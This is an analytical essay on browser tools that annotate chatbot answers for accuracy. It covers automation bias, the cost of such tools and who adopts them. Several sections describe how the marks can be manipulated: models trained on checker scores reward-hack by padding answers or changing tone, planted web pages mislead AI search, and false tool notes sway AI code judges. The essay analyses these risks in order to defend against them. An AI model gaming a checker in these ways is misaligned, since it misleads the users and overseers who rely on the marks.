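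A reassuring label can make people less careful even if it gives no information about quality. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of online comments. People rated faulty arguments 3.35 out of 5 on average when a label credited the comments to a human, compared with 2.40 when there was no label. Ratings of sound arguments hardly changed. People who saw labels crediting a human, with or without AI assistance, also finished about three minutes sooner than the others, who averaged 28 minutes.

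These effects don't always appear. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025), a review of research on AI support for data analysis, describes many studies that found automation bias and others that found little or none. Findings about whether experts show it were also mixed. A tool's effect therefore needs to be tested with the people who use it, on the tasks they do.

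### AI checkers can defer to a tool too

Some annotators pass evidence from one program to an AI judge, which could in principle catch the program's mistakes. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested this arrangement by asking AI models to find security flaws in computer code. They gave the models notes written in the style of a code-analysis program. Some notes were true, but others described a safety check that didn't exist or listed an existing check as missing.

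A model called deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed pieces of code when the notes were true and 64% when they gave false assurances. But it cleared more of the repaired pieces when the notes gave false warnings (79%) than when they were true (67%), because the warning prompted it to look for the check that was supposedly missing, which it then found. In a further test with seven models, false assurances again influenced the verdicts more than false warnings did, although the size of the difference varied.

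In the headline experiment, by contrast, false warnings made people believe true headlines less. The results may differ because a false warning does less harm when users can quickly see that it is wrong. The code contained the evidence that disproved the warning, while a headline gives readers little to check.

In annotators with several stages, a later stage may accept an earlier verdict of "verified" without testing it. In Liu and Gao's experiments, telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably help, and the wording that had seemed most promising failed on new code. Checking each note in a separate request and then showing the model which notes were wrong worked better. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could be due to chance.

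### Showing what the tool did not check

Suppose the 100 claims in the earlier example come with another 100 that the tool can't check, perhaps because the sources are behind a paywall, and that 10 of these are false. If the tool leaves the unchecked claims unmarked too, the reader sees 184 unmarked claims, 13 of them false. If it marks them in grey, the reader can see where 10 of those 13 errors are likely to be.

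The grey mark has to appear beside each claim, because a general explanation of the labels may not prevent the implied truth effect. Its wording matters too, since "unsure" may have made false headlines more believable in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. "Not checked" doesn't suggest that the tool weighed the evidence, but none of these experiments tested that wording.

Readers also need a reason to look at text that passed. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A company that uses an annotator could plant a few errors in unmarked text and see who finds them.

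### Deciding before seeing the flags

A tool could hide its flags until users have made their own checks. In the example, someone who checks 40 claims at random finds four errors. The flags then reveal about four of the remaining six, for a total of about eight errors in 50 checks. Someone who first checks 80 claims would find about nine errors in total, so their total would rise from eight instead of falling to seven. As long as people check as carefully as before, late flags can only add to what they find.

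Liu and Gao cite research in which asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance. But deciding first takes time, and users lose the saving in effort that made the tool attractive. They might also rush their own checks if they know that flags are coming. People who have already formed a view can resist correction, as *Iffy-Or-Not* notes in discussing a similar change. Hidden flags therefore make more sense for a contract or a medical decision than for everyday questions.

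Six of the 22 participants in the FYI study chose to examine the data themselves before using AI. The researchers didn't report whether this made these participants' verdicts more accurate.

### Reducing false alarms

Users who meet too many false alarms may start to ignore the tool. Liu and Gao note that false alarms are a main reason why programmers avoid code-analysis tools. In the example, nine of the 16 flags are false alarms. If users check only half of the flags, they will find 3.5 errors on average, no more than the person who used to check 40 claims at random. The share of errors that users catch is the tool's official detection rate multiplied by the share of flags they check, in this case 70% × 50% = 35%.

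This fatigue could grow as chatbots improve, because a larger share of the flags are false alarms when errors are rare.

A stricter threshold for flagging could help. Suppose it lowers the detection rate to 50% and the false alarm rate to 2%. With 10 false claims in 100, the tool would flag about seven claims, five of them false. Users who check all seven would find five errors, more than users who tire and check only half of the 16 flags. But users who would have checked all 16 would find two fewer errors, and the unmarked text would contain five errors instead of three. The best threshold therefore depends on both the tool's accuracy and how many flags people still check after weeks of use.

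## Can the annotations be manipulated?

The false alarms and missed errors described so far are honest mistakes. But once people rely on the marks, someone may gain from distorting them. That could be the developer of the answering model, the author of a web page, the maker of the annotator or the maker of a malicious browser extension. Most documented cases involve chatbots or other kinds of extension, so part of the danger to annotators is inference:

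| Who could distort the marks | Observed | Only possible so far |
|---|---|---|
| The answering model's developer | Models trained on automatic fact-checking scores gave vaguer or less relevant answers | A chatbot adjusted to avoid a browser extension's flags |
| Authors of web pages | AI search tools repeated planted claims within days | A planted page that earns a false claim a green mark |
| The annotator's maker | Other extensions turned malicious after a change of owner | Marks that favour a sponsor or a political party |
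| A malicious extension | Extensions with millions of users copied their chats | An extension that hides warnings or rewrites answers |

### Answers that satisfy the checker without being truer

Developers often train a model by scoring many of its answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. If the score comes from a checker, the model may learn to raise the score in ways that don't make its answers more accurate. Researchers call this reward hacking.

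Annotations from a word-pattern scanner are easy to manipulate. If the scanner flags "The treaty was definitely signed in 1951" because of the word "definitely", the chatbot can lose the flag by dropping that word, even though the correct year is 1952. Correcting only the year would leave the flag in place. Training on these flags would therefore reward a change of tone rather than a correct date. A company could cause the same problem by telling its chatbot to avoid certain phrases because customers complained about the flags.

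Scanners with more elaborate rules have the same weakness. vspendyala's *YourAIGuard*, a Firefox extension, checks ChatGPT's answers against seven criteria, including structured reasoning, justification and admitting uncertainty where needed. A chatbot could write, "The negotiations ended that spring, so the treaty was probably signed in 1951, although records from the period are incomplete." The reason and caveat might help this answer pass more of the criteria than an answer of just "1952", but none of the seven involves checking the date against a source. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that a claim's surface form isn't enough to predict whether it is true, especially when an AI wrote it, because AI can imitate a truthful style.

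Tone can also influence an AI judge. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), hedges and emphatic words affected the verdicts of every judge tested. The more capable judges were less affected, so current judges may be harder to influence.

Checking each claim against web pages prevents the simplest tricks but leaves others possible. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment at Meta that scored a model's answers based on how many of their claims web sources supported. One high-scoring answer, to the question "Who is Leon Wildes?", said that he was an immigration attorney and that the model had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

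If an answer makes four claims about Wildes and two are right, its accuracy is 50%. Adding 16 correct facts about immigration law raises this to 90% (18 out of 20), although the reader learns nothing more about Wildes. An annotator would mark almost the entire answer green. A model can also raise its accuracy by saying less, since one correct fact is easier to produce than 50.

To prevent both tricks, Chen and colleagues added terms for detail and relevance:

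score = *F* ÷ (*T* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *F*) + μ × *B*

Here *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* is the total number. *B* is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer over the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Chen and colleagues report that training on this score cut the hallucination rate by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks, while the answers contained 23% more correct facts.

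Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results in an independent test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They trained a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with five methods for improving factuality, including Meta's, and found only two significant gains over the untrained model. One was a small improvement from Meta's method on biographies, after they had removed irrelevant claims. The other was misleading because that model's biographies had shrunk to about one sentence. Amatya and colleagues used about a tenth of the original training, so their test doesn't refute Meta's result.

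They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Meta's method, and answers with more of these claims scored higher. But such padding was about as common with the other methods that produced long answers, so the experiment doesn't show that training on the score led to more of it.

A checker's scoring method can reduce the problem. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained on a sliding score gave more superficial answers, while one trained on an all-or-nothing reward kept its answers detailed.

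All these researchers trained models directly on a score. A chatbot developer has little reason to train a model on the score from a browser extension with 26 users. Developers would have more reason to if an annotator became popular, or if they used the same checking software in training. Replacing the marks with the model's own stated confidence wouldn't solve the problem, because *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that deliberate attacks can distort it.

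### Planted web pages

An annotator that searches the web depends on what other people have published there. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily a false page could influence chatbots by writing a blog post claiming he was a world-class hot dog eater. According to Futurism, Google's Gemini and AI Overviews and OpenAI's ChatGPT repeated the claim within 24 hours, while Anthropic's Claude did not. Some answers noted that the post might be a joke, so Germain added "this is not satire" to it, which seemed to remove the doubt. Futurism reports that people already exploit this weakness for more serious purposes, and a marketing consultant described how a company could publish a product ranking that puts its own brand first. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) classifies the episode as an incident in which harm occurred.

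*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a later test in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. One likely reason is that a false claim about a well-known subject has to compete with many accurate pages, while no other page discusses an invented concept.

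Both tests involved tools that answer questions rather than check answers, but an annotator that compares answers with sources could find the same planted page and count it as support. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that corrupted evidence affects an automatic fact-checker's verdict, and that most research in the field assumes sources are honest. If the chatbot and the annotator both rely on the planted page, the user sees what looks like independent confirmation. If the annotator shows its source, the user can at least notice that the only evidence is a personal blog.

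Search companies can try to remove such pages. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine, but that a paper from Cornell Tech shows why the rule is hard to enforce.

### The maker of the annotator

The maker of an annotation tool can slant its marks without falsifying any of them. Suppose a bank sponsors a tool that normally flags statements scoring below 60%, but flags criticism of the bank if it scores below 80%. Criticism scored at 70% would get a warning, while praise with the same score would not, even if both scores were perfectly calibrated. A maker with political aims could do the same by choosing which newspapers count as reliable, or which kinds of claim the tool checks at all. Users would struggle to notice, because each sees only a few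 answers.

There appears to be no documented case of an annotator slanted in this way. But with so few users and no independent tests, one could easily go unnoticed. Outsiders may also pressure an honest maker. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) discusses a tool that would rate public figures by the accuracy of their past statements, and warns that unreliable sources would have an incentive to discredit its ratings or create rival tools.

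A trustworthy maker can also sell the tool to someone else. QuickLens, an extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, was up for sale two days after its publication in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). The store listing showed a new owner on 1 February 2026, and on 17 February users received a malicious update. The original features still worked, so the change was not obvious. eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware* reports that the update asked for wider permissions, removed security protections from web pages and tried to steal data from cryptocurrency wallets. QuickLens had about 7,000 users and had carried a "Featured" badge, which Google gives to extensions that pass a review.

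### Extensions that copy chats

To mark an answer on a chat page, an extension needs permission to read and change the page. The browser can't limit that permission to the chatbot's answers, so the extension can also read the user's questions and anything else on the page, such as the titles of earlier conversations. People discuss their health, money and work with chatbots, so this may be some of the most private text on their computers. The same permission lets the extension delete a red mark or change the answer itself, for example by replacing one wrong dose with another.

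The largest documented case involved Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension for private browsing. It advertised "AI protection" that would warn users about personal data in their prompts and suspicious links in chatbots' answers. The security company Koi found that the extension was copying whole conversations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots and sending them to its maker's servers, even when the user had turned off both the private connection and the warnings.

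Urban VPN Proxy did not collect AI chats until 9 July 2025, when an automatic update added this function. Koi found the same code in other extensions from the same publisher. Together, the extensions had more than 8 million users across the Chrome and Edge stores, and all but one of the listings had a "Featured" badge. The publisher is affiliated with a data broker, and its privacy policy said that it disclosed AI prompts for "marketing analytics purposes". Its Chrome store page said that it did not sell data to third parties, outside of approved uses. Koi sells software that detects risky extensions, so it benefits from alarming findings, but VPN Central's *Malicious Browser Extensions Target ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, DeepSeek* reports that another security firm, G DATA, also found chat-collecting code in Urban VPN.

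In other cases, the usual signs of safety also proved unreliable:

- **A privacy setting:** Microsoft investigated extensions that imitated AI assistants and had about 900,000 installs. Users could decline data collection, but later updates switched it back on.
- **A privacy declaration:** Prompt Optimizer – SecondBrain took chats from nine AI platforms and had about 100,000 users, as 24 Канал's *Шпион в браузере* (2026) also reported. Its maker had declared that it collected no data, according to ThreatCluster's *Chrome Extension Steals AI Prompts from 100k Users Across Multiple Platforms*.
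- **A working product:** Two ad blockers that really did block ads captured AI chats from about 90,000 users, according to Daily Security Review's *PromptSnatcher Extensions Stole AI Chats From 90,000 Users*.

These extensions copied chats, but the reports don't describe any that altered a chatbot's answer or an annotator's marks. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a demonstration that comes closer, in which a malicious extension could manipulate AI assistants built into browsers such as Chrome and Edge.

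### Local processing or a server?

The privacy risk depends partly on where the checking happens. If a tool runs entirely on the user's device, the conversation doesn't have to leave the device. The maker of YourAIGuard says that its extension works this way and makes no outside network requests. If a tool sends text to a server, the company that runs the server can read it, store it or pass it to another AI company, and an attacker who breaks into the server can steal it.

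Some tools disclose that they collect users' chats. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, the *PrompTutor* extension sends chats to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University if the user opts in. The researchers anonymise the chats before storing them, but removing a name may not be enough to hide the user's identity if the user has mentioned a rare illness or an employer.

Local processing limits what YourAIGuard can check. The tool is a 15-megabyte download, far too small to hold a reference library, and without network requests it can't look up the date of a treaty. It has to judge the form of the answer, which a chatbot can improve by changing its tone. A tool that searches for evidence is harder to manipulate this way, but its searches reveal something about what the user is reading. One compromise is to send only the claim, such as "the treaty was signed in 1951", instead of the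 whole conversation.

### What the defences leave open

Narrow permissions limit the damage a bad extension can do. An annotator can request access only to the chatbot's website, as YourAIGuard does, or only to the page on which the user clicks its button. This would keep it away from the user's bank and email. But it could still read the chats, and the QuickLens case shows that a later update can request broader access.

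Outsiders can check published code for hidden data collection or unequal thresholds. Forethought thinks an auditable method is probably essential for trust in ratings. But the version users install from the store may differ from the published code. If a server produces the verdict, the extension's code shows what it sends to the server but not how the server decides. Chatbot developers can also use a published word list to see which words to avoid.

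A fixed reference database keeps out newly planted pages, but it also leaves out much accurate information. Amatya and colleagues checked claims in biographies against the person's Wikipedia article, which supported only about two-fifths of the claims that a web search had supported. Their scoring software gives a true claim without support the same label as a false one, so a chatbot could lose marks for a correct but obscure fact.

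*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traces a checker's mistakes to their causes. When the evidence was easy to find, the checker made 62 errors. It had all the evidence it needed in 56 of them, so a clean database would not have prevented those errors. In a harder test, 37 errors occurred because the evidence wasn't in the database and 28 because the checker failed to retrieve it. Databases of earlier fact-checks are useful because misleading claims often recur, as *Attacks by Content* points out, but they can't help with new claims.

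Another option is to keep searching the open web but limit the influence of any one page. *Attacks by Content* describes a method that can withstand planted passages unless they make up all the results the tool retrieves. This would help with a treaty that many pages describe, but not with an invented concept if only planted pages describe it.

Using a checker from a different model family makes it harder for a chatbot to exploit the checker's biases. But models from different families can make the same mistakes even without manipulation, and the same tone may bias their ratings.

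Tests with hostile inputs are the most direct way to find these weaknesses. An independent tester could write the same false claim in a cautious, a neutral and an emphatic tone, and see whether the mark changes. The tester could also pad answers with irrelevant facts, put planted pages among the search results, and compare how the tool treats rival companies or parties. Forethought suggests changing the evaluation methods periodically so that developers can't optimise for a known test. Even a good result would apply only to the tricks the tester tried and the version they tested, which an automatic update could replace overnight.

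## What can these tools add to other oversight of AI, and who will use them?

Even an annotator that passed all these tests would help only the people who use it. The research group Forethought makes the most developed case for a wider benefit, arguing that public figures and companies would have more reason to be honest if readers could easily see which statements are misleading.

In December 2025, Forethought sketched four tools that would add such information to what people read:

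| Proposal | What the reader would see | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | A short note beside a misleading claim on any website | AI writes notes, and software predicts which ones a large majority of readers would find helpful |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Marks on loaded language, selective quotation or a misrepresented source | AI splits the text into claims, retrieves the cited works and classifies the problems |
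| Reliability tracking | A rating of a person's or organisation's past statements | AI compares factual claims with primary sources, predictions with events, and promises with actions |
| Provenance tracing | The chain of citations and data behind a claim | Software follows the citations back and scores each link in the chain |

The first idea extends a system on the social network X, where a note appears under a post only if readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots already write some of these notes.

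### Would AI developers become more honest?

Forethought compares honesty with corruption. When few people expect honesty, lying carries little penalty, so people lie more and readers can trust less of what they read. Telling the truth is usually the best policy when people expect honesty and investigate suspected lies. Either state can persist, and Forethought hopes that making claims easier to check could move societies towards the honest state. It expects this change to matter more than the help individual readers get.

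The argument works best for politicians, who speak in public under their own names, whereas a chatbot answers in private. If an annotator flags the false ISA limit, only one saver learns of the error, and the developer loses nothing unless that saver switches chatbots. The mark gives the saver little reason to switch, because it doesn't show whether another chatbot would have done better.

The annotator's maker could create more pressure by combining the marks from many users and publishing an error rate for each chatbot. A fair comparison would have to account for differences in what people ask each chatbot. It would also require far more users than any of these tools has now, and those users would have to agree to let their results be used.

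Developers decide how readily a chatbot expresses uncertainty, how much it searches and whether it shows sources. A penalty for errors could influence those decisions, even though developers don't intend most of the chatbot's false statements. Forethought suggests that a provenance tool could assign low trust to AI answers without sources, which would reward developers for answers that others can check. Developers could satisfy a crude version of that rule by adding links, but Onweller and colleagues found that working links often lead to pages that don't support the statement.

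Forethought's fifth proposal, a set of public tests for AI models, seems more likely to change what developers do. The tests would measure things such as calibration, flattery and bias towards the model's maker. Developers could train their models to do well on the tests, and journalists could publish the rankings, without anyone needing to install anything.

### The cost of checking every sentence

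Forethought estimated the cost of running rhetoric highlighting on everything a person reads. Someone who takes two minutes over a page of 20 sentences reads 30 pages an hour. If the tool calls a language model five times for each sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens, the total is:

30 pages × 20 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 3 million tokens an hour

Forethought estimated that the tool would cost at least $1 an hour, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. It concluded that most people couldn't afford to leave the tool on. It also thought that five calls of this length were probably more than necessary.

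Prices for small models have since dropped sharply. Developers charge one rate for input, the text a program sends to the model, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives the rates for a small model that was on sale when Forethought wrote. Today's rates come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and a price list from OpenAI. The last two columns assume that each call uses 800 input tokens and 200 output tokens:

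| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One hour of reading | One AI answer of 20 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | $1 / $5 | $5.40 | 18 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.54 | 2 cents |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $10.80 | 36 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $43.20 | $1.44 |

Annotating an hour of reading every day would cost about $16 a month with the cheapest model, which some people would pay, and about $1,300 a month with Fable 5.2. Web searches would add to both figures, and the cheapest model may well miss more errors.

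Community notes cost less per person than checks on chatbot answers because many readers share one note. Forethought estimated that a note on a post would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people see it. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who must bear the whole cost of checking it. A tool could reuse its verdicts on common claims, such as the ISA limit, until the rules change. It could also check an answer only when the user asks. Checking three doubtful sentences with Fable 5.2 would cost about 22 cents.

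### When a second check helps

Developers, the businesses that deploy chatbots and outside evaluators already look for errors. An annotator adds a check at the moment of reading. Suppose that an existing check misses 20% of errors and that the annotator, used alone, would also miss 20%. What they miss together depends on how far their failures overlap:

share both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

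Suppose a first check and an annotator each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, together they miss 20% × 20% = 4% of errors. If the annotator misses half of the errors that got past the first check, together they miss 10%. If both miss the same errors, together they miss 20%, and the annotator catches no additional errors.

Two checks can miss many of the same errors even if they share no technology, because some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose 80 of 100 errors are easy, and each check catches 95% of them. The other 20 are hard, and each check catches only 20% of those. Each check alone misses four easy errors and 16 hard ones, or 20% in total. If the second check also missed only 20% of the errors left by the first, four would remain. Instead, about 13 remain, and nearly all are hard. An annotator that does well on a mixed set of errors could therefore do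 much worse on those that remain after the developer's own testing.

This matters for products that advertise several opinions. ProductMinds.AI advertises that *DoubleChecks* gives verdicts from "3 independent AIs". If each AI missed 20% of errors and they were independent, all three would miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. If they shared blind spots, the figure could be as high as 20%. The store page gives no measure of the overlap. Everything Threads says that in the current Chrome version of *LiveScope*, Claude judges the answers of five chatbots, including Claude itself. An annotator that looks up the treaty in an official record would add more to a developer's checks than another model answering from memory.

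False alarms accumulate too. If each of two checks wrongly flags 10% of true statements, and the user sees every flag, between 10% and 20% of true statements will be flagged, or 19% if the checks are independent.

### Omissions, slanted advice and AI agents

Annotators work best on statements that someone could look up. Suppose the saver asks where to put £20,000, and the chatbot describes one bank's ISA in five true sentences without mentioning that other banks pay more interest. Every sentence should get a green mark, but the advice is poor. *LiveScope* is also meant to flag answers that skip much of what the user asked, but that wouldn't help here because the saver never asked about other banks.

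A slant is hard to recognise in a single answer. One recommendation of a bank may be justified, but a chatbot that recommends the same bank in 90 of 100 questions, whichever bank has the better rate, is biased. Forethought's proposed tests of AI models would include "flip tests", which swap the company or political side in otherwise identical questions and look for systematic differences in the answers. An annotator that checks only one answer can't make this comparison. Rhetoric highlighting could catch loaded wording or selective quotation, but a recommendation can be slanted without either.

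Annotators can do even less about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as moving money or deleting files. An annotator could mark the sentence "I transferred £500 to your savings account", but only the bank's records would confirm it, and the warning would come too late to stop a wrong transfer. Preventing one requires limits on what the agent may do, or a monitor that checks each action before it happens. Annotators also do nothing to stop people who use AI to cause harm, since those people have no reason to install one.

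Users who can't judge evidence can reach the wrong conclusion even about a statement that can be checked. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that looking up a false story can make people more likely to believe it. An annotator that finds the sources spares users the search, but they still have to tell a sound medical trial from a weak one, and those who can't would be better off asking a pharmacist.

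### Who installs a checking tool?

Ad blockers look like a strong counterexample to the common objection, raised against proposals like Forethought's, that hardly any browser extension becomes popular. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people, or about 30% of internet users, used an ad blocker in the last quarter of 2025. eyeo is an ad-blocking company, but surveys by the research firm GWI found a similar share, with 21% of consumers using ad blockers regularly and another 11% occasionally, according to eMarketer's *FAQ on ad blocking*.

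However, many of these people don't use an extension. eyeo's count also includes browsers, apps and other products that offer ad blocking as a feature, and 629 million of the users block ads on mobile devices. Mobile use has grown by 27% since 2023, while desktop use has fallen by 4%. Ad blocking is also an easier task, since it removes a nuisance without any effort from the user, while an annotator adds marks to the page and gives the user more to do.

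The Verification Plugin, a Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users, is a closer comparison. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a part of it that journalists and fact-checkers helped to design. Users submit a web page, image or video, and the software looks for matches among known fakes and marks signs such as persuasion techniques and machine-written text. The researchers surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, and 61% said they used the tool often or very often. These people are probably keener than most, but they rated the assistant only 3.56 out of 5. Still, an extension can evidently find a large audience when checking is part of people's jobs.

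Extensions that mark AI answers have almost no users by comparison. The stores list 26 users for *Hallucination detector for ChatGPT*, although its description invites people to join "thousands of users". They list 22 for *Verol*, 13 for *GPT Fact Check & Prompts* (the extension for pinock.io), and seven for *DoubleChecks*. *LiveScope* has five on Chrome and one on the Firefox page from Everything Threads. The total is 74, not counting anyone who uses a maker's website instead.

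Forethought accepts that most people won't look for such tools, though it wonders whether one could sell the way antivirus software does. It suggests starting with people who urgently need them, such as journalists, peer reviewers and legislative staff. These users have a reason to pay and usually know enough to judge the evidence. One of Forethought's ideas for a first product is a button that checks whether a cited paper supports a sentence. People who don't use the tools could then benefit indirectly, as people rely on weather forecasts without looking at satellite data.

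### An experiment with labels in daily use

The closest thing to a test of an annotator in daily life is a study of labels on news sites. NewsGuard's browser extension puts a green shield beside reliable news sites and a red one beside unreliable sites, in search results, in social media feeds and on the sites themselves. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,337 adults in the United States in mid-2020 and gave a random group an incentive to install the extension. They also had browsing records for 968 participants.

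Over three to four weeks, the labels had no measurable average effect on how reliable people's news sources were, their trust in the media, or their belief in false claims about Covid-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement. The experiment was large enough to rule out all but very small average effects. It is less clear how many people had the labels. Aslett and colleagues report that 95% of the group passed an automatic check for the extension at the start, but elsewhere they say 57% installed it. Even if the lower figure is right, the estimated effects on those who installed it would be small.

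Most participants had little to correct, since more than 65% had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment. Among the tenth with the least reliable news sources, the average reliability score rose by 5.4% while the labels were on, and was 8.6% above its earlier level in the two weeks after the labels stopped working. These people may have learned which sites to avoid. But the researchers looked at this group only after finding no average effect, so the result needs confirmation.

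An AI annotator would have more to flag than a site label does, because it marks individual statements and because chatbots make some errors even for careful users. The experiment still shows that people can install a label and feel comfortable with it without changing their behavior. Of those who installed NewsGuard, 94% felt neutral or positive about it.

It also doesn't show who would install the labels without an incentive. Nieman Lab's *Do browser extensions keep anyone away from fake news sites?* (2022) questions how many ordinary news readers would install them.

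### Building the checks into browsers and chatbots

Few people have chosen to install NewsGuard themselves. The Chrome store lists 20,000 users and the Firefox store 1,544. NewsGuard has tried to reach more people through other companies. Aslett and colleagues report that by 2022 it came free with Microsoft's Edge browser, and that more than 200 million people could get it free through such partnerships, but this figure doesn't measure how many turned it on.

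Social networks have gone further and run the checks themselves. *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the notes that users write for X, YouTube, TikTok and Meta's networks. Readers see these notes without installing anything, but each company controls who may contribute and how the system selects notes. All four companies say they use X's published method, yet only X releases its code and data. TikTok and YouTube didn't accept the researchers as contributors. Meta announced its notes would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States, so a built-in system can also displace outside checkers.

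A chatbot developer would have the same kind of control over a built-in annotator. Moving the annotator into the browser doesn't necessarily remove that control, because Google and Microsoft make both browsers and chatbots.

As a compromise, developers could open their chat pages to outside annotators and let users choose one, as browsers let people choose a search engine. The annotator would set its own thresholds and publish its own error rates. The developer could also give it the token probabilities, which an extension can't read from the page. But the developer could withdraw this access when the marks became inconvenient, so the annotator's independence would depend on a contract or law that prevents this.
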